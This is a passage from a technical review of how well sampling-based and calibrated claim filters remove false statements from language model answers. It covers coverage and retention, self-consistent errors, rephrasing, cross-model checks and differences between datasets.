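In one example from Noh and colleagues, a response comparing arthritis with reactive arthritis lists several symptoms of reactive arthritis, and the labels mark two of them, joint stiffness and fatigue, as false. FSC-KG failed to remove both, so the response counts as a failure. But joint stiffness is a well-known symptom of reactive arthritis, so the label probably means only that the reference answer didn't mention it.

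In ExpertQA, specialists from 32 fields wrote questions from their work and checked the claims in the models' answers. Noh and colleagues call it the most rigorously labelled of their three datasets and used it to test the calibrated filters, but they left it out of the comparison with sampling-based checks. The coverage figures for those checks therefore depend entirely on a language model's labels.

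### Other tests

Few published tests report coverage for sampling-based filters, and even fewer report it for a cut-off that isn't calibrated to a target. Mohri and Hashimoto tested a frequency score under the rule that every remaining claim must be true, but on only 25 hand-labelled biographies. Cherian and colleagues did the same on thousands of responses, and they drew their samples from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same model that wrote the responses, so theirs was a real self-check. Both teams chose the cut-off to reach a given coverage, so their results mainly show how much text survives at that coverage, not what coverage a developer would get from an arbitrary cut-off such as 0.5.

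Cherian and colleagues had the same difficulty with biographies. In one experiment, they tried to keep most of the claims in each biography and calculated the probability of an error-free result they could guarantee. Using a combination of scores that need no repeated sampling, they could seldom guarantee more than 50%. When they tested the scores one at a time, the frequency score was one of the two that allowed the strongest guarantees. For their main biography experiments, they relaxed the standard by allowing up to three false claims per response.

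Research on newer models has mostly measured other things. Bouchard and colleagues tested sampling-based scores on models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their main measures concern individual claims. Chen and colleagues measured coverage for open models such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss, using scores that don't compare sampled responses. Some of these scores resemble a self-consistency check because they average five runs, but each run had a model rate the claims in the same response again. The averaging therefore reduces variation in the ratings and doesn't test whether the answer would recur. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also requires every remaining claim to be correct and calibrates its cut-off to a target with an adjustment for each prompt.

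The lack of tests on recent models matters because GPT-3.5-Turbo's error rate is a poor guide to theirs. Rehman and Yeh provide one unfiltered figure for a 2026 model, GPT-6 Luna, which answered 60 questions from Natural Questions after searching a collection of Wikipedia passages. Of its answers, 65.33% contained only supported claims, compared with 64.83% for the older and much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and each model checked its own claims, so the similar scores don't show that the two are equally reliable. They do suggest that unsupported claims are still common enough in a current model's answers for a filter to be useful, even when the model can look up evidence before it writes.

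## Why one missed false claim is enough to fail a response

A response passes only if the filter removes every false claim in it, so even a low rate of misses can fail many responses. Suppose a response contains k false claims and the filter misses each one with probability m, independently of the others. It catches any given one with probability 1 − m, and it catches all of them with probability

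Coverage = (1 − m)^k

A filter that misses one false claim in ten clears 90% of responses with one false claim, 81% of those with two and 59% of those with five. Solving the formula for m gives the highest miss rate that a target allows:

| False claims in the response | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
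| 10 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

FactSelfCheck's text variant caught 95% of the false facts in the old GPT-3 passages. At that rate, it would fall short of the 90% target for any response with more than two errors. The passages averaged 15.6 false facts each, which gives a coverage of about 47% under the formula. The published counts are consistent with coverage from 26% to more than 80%.

### Errors that cluster

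The formula assumes that every response has the same number of false claims. Suppose instead that 100 responses contain 200 false claims, and a filter misses 10% of them. If each response has two, 81 responses pass. If 20 responses have ten each, the other 80 pass because they have no false claims, and about seven of the 20 also pass, for a total of 87. Coverage is higher in the second case, although the filter misses the same share of false claims in both.

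Misses can cluster too. If a filter misses either all the false claims in a response or none of them, coverage is 1 − m regardless of k. Coverage is lowest, at 1 − km, when no response contains more than one miss. With five false claims per response and a 10% miss rate, coverage can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and the formula's 59% is near the bottom of that range.

Noh and colleagues make a similar independence assumption when they work out the best possible filter, but they acknowledge that real claims can overlap or depend on each other. One of their medical answers contains separate claims that reactive arthritis is a type of arthritis and that it is a form of arthritis. If a false statement were split into two claims this way, a filter would probably catch both or miss both.

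They also tested giving their scoring models all of a response's claims together instead of one at a time, and the results hardly changed. At a 90% target, retention stayed at 0.52 for low-risk medical answers and fell from 0.41 to 0.38 for high-risk ones. This suggests that models can score claims separately without losing much, but it doesn't show whether false claims, or a filter's misses, tend to occur together.

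### The effect of length

Longer responses give a filter more chances to fail. Suppose a response has n claims, a share f of all claims is false, and the filter misses a share m of the false ones. Each claim then has a probability of f × m of being a false claim that survives. If claims are independent,

Coverage = (1 − f × m)^n

The medical answers in MedLFQA average 16.9 claims, and the WikiBio biographies average 26.9. If 20% of the claims are false and the filter misses 10% of those, 2% of the original claims in both datasets are false and remain after filtering. Coverage is 71% for the medical answers and 58% for the biographies. To reach 90% coverage, a filter could miss at most one false claim per 161 original claims in the medical answers and one per 256 in the biographies.

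Length explains only part of the difference in coverage that Noh and colleagues measured. SelfCheck's coverage was 0.56 on MedLFQA and 0.12 on the biographies. If the rate of surviving errors were the same in both, the biographies' extra length would lower coverage only to about 0.40. Either more of the original claims in the biographies were surviving errors, or those errors were spread over a larger share of the responses.

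### Which claims the filter removes

Retention combines two quantities that a user would want to know separately. Noh and colleagues split it as follows:

R = ρ × TPR + (1 − ρ) × FPR

Here R is retention and ρ is the share of all claims that are true. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true claims that the filter keeps, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of false claims that it keeps. In the made-up example with four responses and a cut-off of 0.5, the filter kept 12 of the 16 true claims and one of the four false ones, so R = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

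The split pools the claims from all responses, while published retention figures average over responses. The two can differ when a filter treats long and short responses differently, so the calculations below are approximate.

The split also limits how many false claims a filter can have caught. Writing f for the false-claim share, 1 − ρ, the share of claims removed is

1 − R = ρ × (1 − TPR) + f × (1 − FPR)

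The first term on the right is the true claims removed, which can't be negative. The second term is therefore at most 1 − R, and dividing by f gives

Share of false claims caught = 1 − FPR ≤ (1 − R) / f

SelfCheck retained 97% of claims on both datasets. If 20% of the claims were false, it caught at most 3% / 20% = 15% of them, and only if every claim it removed was false. On average it removed about half a claim per medical answer and 0.8 claims per biography, which would leave most responses unchanged.

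The limit depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of claims are false. If 5% were false, SelfCheck could have caught up to 60% of them. If 28% were false, as in the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies that Bouchard and colleagues tested, it could have caught at most 11%.

Noh and colleagues give the number of claims in each dataset but not how many are false, and the instructions MLAI-Yonsei published with the code don't include that figure either. The coverage results set only a loose minimum. After SelfCheck's filtering, 220 of the 500 medical answers and 440 of the 500 biographies still contained at least one false claim, so at least 2.6% of the medical claims and 3.3% of the biographical ones are false. Anyone with the labelled files could find the actual shares by counting the labels.

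The false-claim share matters even more for FSC-KG, the graph version of FactSelfCheck. On WikiBio it kept 70% of the claims, yet 63% of the biographies still failed. It may seem to have removed the wrong claims, since it deleted about eight per biography and usually left an error behind. The table shows what its coverage of 0.37 and retention of 0.70 would imply for three assumed false-claim shares, if every biography had the same number of false claims and the misses were independent:

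| Assumed false-claim share | False claims per biography | False claims caught | True claims deleted | Share of deleted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 69% | 26% | 77% |
| 20% | 5.4 | 83% | 17% | 45% |
| 30% | 8.1 | 88% | 5% | 12% |

If 10% of the claims were false, most of the deletions were mistakes. If 30% were false, nearly all the deletions were correct, and the biographies failed because the filter still missed about one error in eight. The assumptions fail at 40%, because the filter would have had to catch 91% of the false claims to reach a coverage of 0.37, but it deleted too few claims to catch more than 75%. That coverage would be possible only if the false claims or the misses clustered. Clustering would also change the rows of the table, because a filter could reach the same coverage while catching fewer false claims, and more of its deletions would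 have been true claims.

### Coverage before filtering

The comparison by Noh and colleagues leaves out coverage before filtering, so SelfCheck's 0.56 on MedLFQA doesn't show how much the filter helped. If coverage was already 0.55, the filter did almost nothing, but if it was 0.30, the filter nearly doubled the number of error-free answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto do report unfiltered coverage. They labelled GPT-4's responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets: biographies, Natural Questions and MATH, a collection of mathematical word problems. They then filtered the responses with the frequency score:

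| Dataset | Coverage before filtering | Coverage after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

Reaching 80% coverage meant a gain of at least 50 percentage points for the biographies, but the Natural Questions answers were already close to 80% without a filter. To gain 15 points, the filter had to remove about a quarter of the claims in Natural Questions but only about a tenth in MATH. With 50 responses per dataset, each coverage figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so only the large gain on biographies is beyond doubt.

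### Is the standard too strict?

One objection to requiring every claim to be true is that a long, mostly accurate answer fails because of one false claim. An alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of false claims among those the filter keeps.

Coverage can vary widely at the same false discovery rate. Suppose 100 filtered responses have 20 claims each, and 5% of all these claims are false, so the false discovery rate is 5%. If every response contains one false claim, coverage is zero. If five responses are entirely false and the rest are error-free, coverage is 95%.

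Meeting the strict standard also limits the false discovery rate. At 90% coverage, the share of false claims is zero in at least nine responses out of ten and can't exceed 100% in the others, so the average is at most 10%. The reverse doesn't hold, because the false discovery rate can be 5% even when every response contains a false claim and coverage is therefore zero.

A per-claim standard can also let dangerous errors through. In the answer comparing amitriptyline and alprazolam, 9.5% of the claims are false, so a set of answers like it would meet a 10% limit with no filtering, despite the misleading claim about confusion.

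Padding an answer with trivial truths also lowers its share of false claims without making it more reliable. One of the claims in the arthritis answer, for example, is that reactive arthritis is a condition. Adding such claims can't make a failed response pass under the strict standard. The share of false claims also depends on how the software splits the text. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that there is no agreed way to divide a text into claims, and that calling a text 90% factual makes no sense without one.

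They nevertheless tried a compromise, requiring only a chosen fraction of each response's remaining claims to be true. The gains were small. One likely reason is that filtered responses are short. If fewer than ten claims remain, a 90% requirement allows no false claims.

A standard that requires only a certain share of claims to be true is also harder to guarantee, because raising the cut-off can turn a passing response into a failing one, which can't happen under the strict standard. For example, a response with nine true claims out of ten meets a 90% requirement, but if a higher cut-off removes one of the true claims, only eight out of nine are true and the response fails. Mohri and Hashimoto handle this by accepting a cut-off for a response only if every higher one also meets the requirement.

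Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *Conformal Policy Control* to limit the false discovery rate in medical question answering. Their search starts with the strictest cut-off and loosens it for as long as the average error on labelled examples stays within the limit. They report that this controls the error rate more tightly than existing methods and keeps more of the true claims.

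*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) limits the same rate for models that describe images. It calibrates on 400 labelled responses and allows for up to 20,000 candidate cut-offs. With so many, some are likely to look safe by chance. After correcting for this, a nominal limit of 10% false claims becomes a guaranteed limit of 17%, which holds with 90% confidence. A filter can also meet a per-claim limit by deleting everything because, as with coverage, an emptied response counts as free of error.

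The better standard depends on how people use the text. A patient who acts on an answer without checking it needs every claim to be true, so coverage is the relevant figure. An editor who checks each claim before publication mainly needs to know how many errors to expect, which a per-claim rate gives directly. Rehman and Yeh report both, along with retention and the non-empty rate. The per-claim rate can't be calculated from coverage alone. If all the filtered medical answers were equally long, SelfCheck's coverage of 0.56 would be compatible with a false discovery rate anywhere from about 3% to 44%.

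## False claims that the model repeats in every sample

A self-consistency check can't catch a false claim that appears in every sample. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether pi is smaller than 3.2, and it gave the same wrong answer each time. A check would therefore give that answer the top consistency score.

### Why more samples don't help

The frequency score estimates the probability p that the model makes a claim each time it answers. More samples make the estimate more precise. Its typical error is √(p(1 − p)/N) for N samples, so with p = 0.8 it is about 0.18 for five samples and 0.04 for 100. But the score settles at 0.8 whether the claim is true or false, because it measures only how often the model makes the claim.

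Suppose a model gives the same wrong birth year for a scientist 99% of the time. The chance that 15 samples all repeat the error is 0.99^15, or 86%. With 100 samples the chance falls to 37%, so at least one sample will probably differ, but the consistency score is still about 0.99. A true claim that the model makes 99% of the time gets the same score, so no cut-off can separate the true claim from the false one.

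False claims that every sample supports get the top score, so they limit coverage. If 15% of responses contain such a claim, coverage can't exceed 85% unless the filter also deletes top-scoring claims, which would delete every claim.

A better formula for combining the samples wouldn't help much either. To estimate how much information the samples contain, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, measured how far each sampled answer entailed each of the others. They then trained a neural network to predict from all these measurements whether the model's original answer was wrong. On two sets of short questions, the best existing checks were almost as accurate as the network.

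### Error counts in larger models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample a self-consistent error. They identify these errors in four steps:

1. The model answers a question at temperature 0.
2. A second model compares the answer with a reference answer.
3. If the answer is wrong, the first model answers the same question 15 more times at temperature 0.5.
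4. An NLI model compares all 16 answers in pairs. Two answers are equivalent if each entails the other.

The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers are equivalent. If even one differs, the error is inconsistent.

Tan and colleagues tested nine models on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Five were Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four were Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly with model size.

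Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the mistakes that remain. As a made-up example, a small model might make 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one 100 of each. A check that catches every inconsistent error and no self-consistent ones would find 75% of the small model's errors but only 50% of the large model's, although the large model is still more accurate.

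The number of errors that repeat in every sample depends on the temperature. Suppose a model chooses between a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and a right one with probability 0.1 at temperature 1. Fifteen samples would all be wrong 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 0.99, and all 15 would be wrong 83% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as self-consistent would therefore not repeat in every sample at temperature 1, the setting that SelfCheckGPT uses.

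The nine models also date from 2024, so the test doesn't show whether the trend continues in today's much more capable models.

### How well detectors find these errors

Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting errors, including semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies. The software groups answers that mean the same thing and, in the simplest version, computes

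Semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. If ten samples all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings it is 0.69, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. High entropy marks a likely error.

The table gives the AUROC, here the probability that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a correct one.

| Model | SciQ, inconsistent errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
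|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Most of the AUROC results for self-consistent errors are below chance because some correct answers vary between samples. An error with zero entropy is ranked as safer than a correct answer that varies, and it ties with a correct answer that doesn't. AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking, so if 80% of correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

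Semantic entropy was almost certain to do poorly on these errors, because Tan and colleagues had selected them for their agreement across samples. The results for methods that don't compare samples are more informative, because these methods also did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones. The average probability of the answer's tokens scored even lower, at 0.46 to 0.63 for self-consistent errors.

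All these tests used questions with short answers, so applying the results to long responses is an inference. A false claim is unlikely to appear in every sampled biography unless it concerns something that nearly all of them mention, such as a profession or birth year. But with a frequency score and a cut-off of 0.5, a false claim passes the filter even if it appears in only half of the samples.

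### Possible causes

Tan and colleagues suggest two causes, widespread misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training, but they didn't test either.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) provides some evidence that models repeat certain errors consistently. Ganesh and colleagues gave 16 older models multiple-choice questions and varied details of the prompt, such as the order of the options. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common myths, stayed the same when the prompt changed. Far more of the answers changed on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, which suggests that the models were guessing.

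Persistent errors also appeared on Med-HALT. One question described a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Whatever the order of the options, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. The version without instruction training switched between answers.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common detection scores track consistency rather than correctness. The evidence is mixed for the score they adapted from SelfCheckGPT. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, it separated consistent from inconsistent answers more clearly than right from wrong ones. On Wiki-FACTOR, which is based on Wikipedia, it separated right from wrong answers more clearly.

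The other suspected cause is post-training. Developers usually train a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This can narrow the range of its answers.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the frequency of an answer matches its accuracy. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and calculated the share that gave the most common answer. The model is calibrated if answers with a 70% share are right 70% of the time. In a calibrated model, an answer that appears in nearly every sample is nearly always right, so self-consistent errors are rare.

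Across more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, base models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, regardless of size. Post-trained models were often overconfident, meaning their most common answer was right less often than its frequency suggested.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. Base training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. If answers that each make up 70% of a model's samples are right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would reduce the penalty, so training should remove the mismatch. Methods that reward preferred answers don't have this corrective effect.

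A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B fits this explanation. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of answers that people or other models preferred, was much less well calibrated.

Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia as a whole and still repeat a popular myth every time. Step-by-step reasoning can also make agreement between samples understate accuracy. When base models reasoned before answering mathematics problems, their most common answer was usually right even when only a small share of samples gave it, so a filter would risk deleting correct answers.

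The size of the narrowing varies greatly between models. In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) drew ten samples for each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped the answers by overlapping pairs of letters. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. For post-trained models from other families, the share was only 0.5% to 5.5%. The exact shares are uncertain because this method could put "born in 1980" and "born in 1981" in the same group.

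Raising the temperature helped only a little. In a smaller test with five samples per question, all five answers fell into one group for 62% of the questions at temperature 0.3, and still did for 38% at 1.5.

### Rephrasing the question

Some errors depend on how the user asks. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues selected questions that a model had answered correctly several times in a row, then put them in a new context, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and in 10% to 40% of these, the model's certainty was above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. When Simhi and colleagues rejected answers with low certainty, a measure based on sample diversity let through more of these errors than either of two measures based on probabilities.

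Since the models could answer the original questions correctly, varying the wording could expose such errors when repeating the same prompt doesn't. SAC3 is an early check of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The model writes ten questions that mean the same as the original.
2. The model answers each one.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original pair. The score depends on how many of them have the same meaning.

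Comparing pairs matters because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. In one example, the model answered "Is 3691 a prime number?" three times and said each time that it was not, twice giving 7 and 13 as divisors and once giving 7 and 19. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 were itself and one, it correctly answered yes.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC3 with an ordinary self-check of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. They also put the rephrased questions to a second model, Guanaco 33B. The table gives the AUROC:

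| Questions | Self-check | Rephrased questions | Rephrased questions, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.66 | 0.99 | not reported |
| US senators | 0.56 | 1.00 | not reported |
| HotpotQA | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The near-perfect results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. In the prime-number test, the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves, and every number was prime. A model that said "yes" to every rephrased question would have got a perfect score without recognising any primes. The senator questions have the same weakness, because the right answer was always "no". The other two sets contain real model answers that people labelled, and the gain from rephrasing was about 0.07 on those sets.

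Rephrasing may be especially useful for post-trained models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that changes in wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers. But rephrasing can't expose an error that the model makes with every wording.

### Checking with a second model

Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

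This figure comes from one pair of models, the second five times as large as the first. It also leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in most but not all samples. A check that used Llama's samples could therefore miss more than 9.6% of these errors. Noh and colleagues' comparison used such a check, with samples from Llama and responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Tan and colleagues used the difference between models to build a cross-model probe. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled answers to recognise errors in a model's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The cross-model version also passes the question and answer through a second model, trains another probe on that model's hidden states, and combines the two:

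Error score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The weight λ is the value that works best on a separate set of labelled answers. The table shows the range of AUROC for self-consistent errors across four models and two question sets:

| Training and test questions | First model's probe | Cross-model probe |
|---|---|---|
| From the same set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.81–0.93 |
| From different sets | 0.69–0.79 | 0.79–0.88 |

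For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions, adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.88. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weight was λ = 1, so the first model's hidden states added nothing. A developer could use the λ = 1 version even when a company keeps the first model's internals secret, because it needs only the first model's answer. Unlike an ordinary self-consistency check, the method needs labelled answers for training.

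Adding a second model also helps when a check only compares text. Xue and colleagues found that including a second model's answers raised the best accuracy their neural network could reach, even when the second model was weaker than the first.

Checking answers against a second model fails when that model doesn't answer. In a version of the senator test that contained only wrong answers, checking against Guanaco 33B caught 46% of them and checking against a smaller model, Falcon 7B, caught 21%, because both models often refused to answer. Rephrasing the questions for the original model caught 97%.

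In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) tested the idea on newer models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Qwen wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the software had to select one. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen's own most common answer was right 37% of the time, while the answer that most of the models agreed on was right 57% of the time. The exam has only 30 problems, but the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose only from 33% to 36%, which could be chance.

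### Errors that models share

Agreement between models can't expose an error they all make. Liu measured how often every model in the panel gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, 3% of the GPQA questions, and 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

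The 60% figure can be consistent with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model got right. If the second model were wrong on 16% of the questions and repeated the first model's error in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%. Multiple-choice questions also make matching errors more likely because they offer only a few wrong answers.

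The problem may be worse in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but correct answers were often outvoted.

Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

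Models from different companies may repeat the same false claim because they are trained on much of the same public internet. If a false date or a popular myth appears on many websites, all of the models can learn it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers this explanation for correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Those correlations are weak evidence for it, however, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, whatever their training. Checking claims against a source outside the models could expose a shared error, unless the source contains it too.

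## Why coverage varies between datasets, topics and settings

A filter's coverage can change because a rerun draws new samples, or because the questions or settings differ. New samples can easily change whether a single response passes, but they have little effect on the average over a large test set, so they don't explain the wide gaps between test sets.

### Sampling noise

If a claim appears in a share p = 0.4 of answers, its frequency score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.22 with N = 5 samples and 0.11 with N = 20.

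Suppose a false claim has a 40% chance of appearing in each sample, and a filter keeps only claims found in more than half of the samples. With five samples, the claim survives if at least three contain it, which happens 32% of the time. With 20 samples, at least 11 must contain it, which happens 13% of the time. With enough samples, the filter would almost always remove it.

With an even number of samples, a claim can also appear in exactly half of them. The table shows how often the false claim survives if the filter removes such ties and if it keeps them:

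| Samples | Ties removed | Ties kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 52% |
| 5 | 32% | 32% |
| 10 | 17% | 37% |
| 20 | 13% | 24% |
| 100 | 2% | 3% |

A filter that removes only scores below 0.5 keeps ties, so a fifth sample cuts the false claim's chance of surviving from 52% to 32%. Removing ties also deletes more true claims. With 20 samples, a true claim that appears in 60% of answers is lost 24% of the time if ties are removed and 13% of the time if they are kept.

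The effect on a whole response is larger. If a response contains five such false claims, and they survive independently, a filter that removes ties passes all five 15% of the time with five samples and 51% of the time with 20. The extra samples also make the result harder to predict, because two runs would disagree about this response 25% of the time with five samples each and half the time with 20 each.

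Over many responses these changes mostly cancel out. For 500 responses with independently drawn samples, the standard deviation of coverage between reruns is at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.02, so nearly all reruns would fall within 0.04 of their average. Random variation in the samples can't explain why SelfCheck's coverage was 0.56 on medical answers and 0.12 on biographies in the comparison by Noh and colleagues.

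### Why a stable ranking can hide changing decisions

Studies that vary the number of samples usually measure the effect on rankings, which is small. In 2023, Manakul and colleagues ranked passages by their average sentence score and compared this ranking with one by human annotators. For the Prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 78.30 with 20 samples and 76.41 with four, on a scale where identical rankings score 100.

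*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) found similar stability for short answers. The AUROC of SelfCheckGPT's n-gram variant and of semantic entropy barely changed when the number of samples rose from 10 to 15 to 20.

These results don't show that a filter would make the same decisions with fewer samples. A passage in the SelfCheckGPT test has about eight sentences, so even with four samples its score averages about 32 judgments, and much of the noise cancels. A filter would decide on each claim from only four judgments, so less of the noise would cancel.

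A ranking measure also has no cut-off. If a false claim's score rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its rank may hardly change, but a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 now keeps the claim, so the response fails.

### Errors in matching claims to samples

A check also has to judge whether each sample supports each claim. Suppose the model that does this misses 20% of real support and wrongly reports support in 5% of samples that don't contain the claim. A true claim that appears in 60% of answers then has an average score of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter keeps or removes it almost at random. More samples don't help, because the score settles at 0.50 instead of 0.60.

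Different judging models can give different average scores for the same text. In the test of GPT-3 and ChatGPT by Manakul and colleagues, one model labelled 55% of the pairs of sentences and samples as supported, and the other labelled 46%. Switching judges would therefore move the average score by 0.09, and a fixed cut-off would remove a different amount of text. The passage ranking hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of 76.41 for ChatGPT and 74.69 for GPT-3 using four samples.

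The wording of the judge's instructions seems to matter less. Sawczyn and colleagues gave the Prompt variant longer instructions with examples, and its AUC-PR for false sentences fell from 93.60 to 93.38. They didn't test whether the new wording changed decisions at a fixed cut-off.

Extracting facts adds another source of error. FactSelfCheck found no facts in 1.15% of the sentences from the SelfCheckGPT passages, and in 6.08% of those from a second dataset with more varied questions. It gives these sentences a default score of 0.5, so a sentence-level filter keeps all of them or none, depending only on the cut-off.

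Matching can also hide real differences between samples. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) drew several answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, using a numerical measure of text similarity. When all the samples for a question fall into one group, semantic entropy can't flag a wrong answer. Among the questions with wrong answers, the share where this happened ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, to 99% on summaries of synthetic financial texts with easily confused names.

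Some of the financial summaries did differ in useful ways. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on them, no better than chance. A version that used how similar the answers were, without sorting them into groups, reached 0.75, so the grouping had discarded evidence in the samples. But the same version scored only 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini, so this remedy isn't reliable.

### Differences between datasets

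Sawczyn and colleagues tested the same checks on two datasets. The first was the set of GPT-3 biographies from the SelfCheckGPT test. They built the second, FavaMultiSamples, from 460 passages that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote in answer to a wide range of questions, and drew 20 samples for each. The table gives the AUC-PR for finding false sentences and for finding true ones:

| Check | GPT-3 biographies, false | GPT-3 biographies, true | FavaMultiSamples, false | FavaMultiSamples, true |
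|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 27.04 | 21.70 | 78.30 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Prompt | 93.60 | 74.30 | 46.91 | 88.39 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 | 66.08 | 32.58 | 85.64 |
| FactSelfCheck, text | 92.45 | 65.55 | 42.80 | 86.15 |
| FactSelfCheck, judged graph | 91.82 | 64.64 | 40.63 | 85.01 |
| FactSelfCheck, graph frequency | 88.48 | 53.86 | 48.52 | 80.21 |

The Prompt variant's score for false sentences fell by 47 points between the datasets. Much of the drop comes from the lower share of false sentences, which was 73% in the biographies and 22% in FavaMultiSamples. When false sentences are rarer, a check that ranks sentences equally well has lower precision because it flags more true sentences for every false one it finds.

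A rough calculation can separate the effect of a lower share of false sentences from the effect of worse ranking. If the scores of true and false sentences follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC-PR of 93.60 on the biographies corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86. With the same AUROC and 22% false sentences, the AUC-PR would be about 66. The lower share of false sentences thus accounts for about 28 of the 47 points. The other 19 reflect worse ranking, equivalent to a fall in AUROC from about 0.86 to 0.75.

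The table supports this conclusion without the bell-curve assumption. The Prompt variant scored 74.30 for true sentences in the biographies, where they made up 27% of sentences, but only 46.91 for false sentences in FavaMultiSamples, where they made up 22%. The small difference in these percentages can't explain such a large gap in scores.

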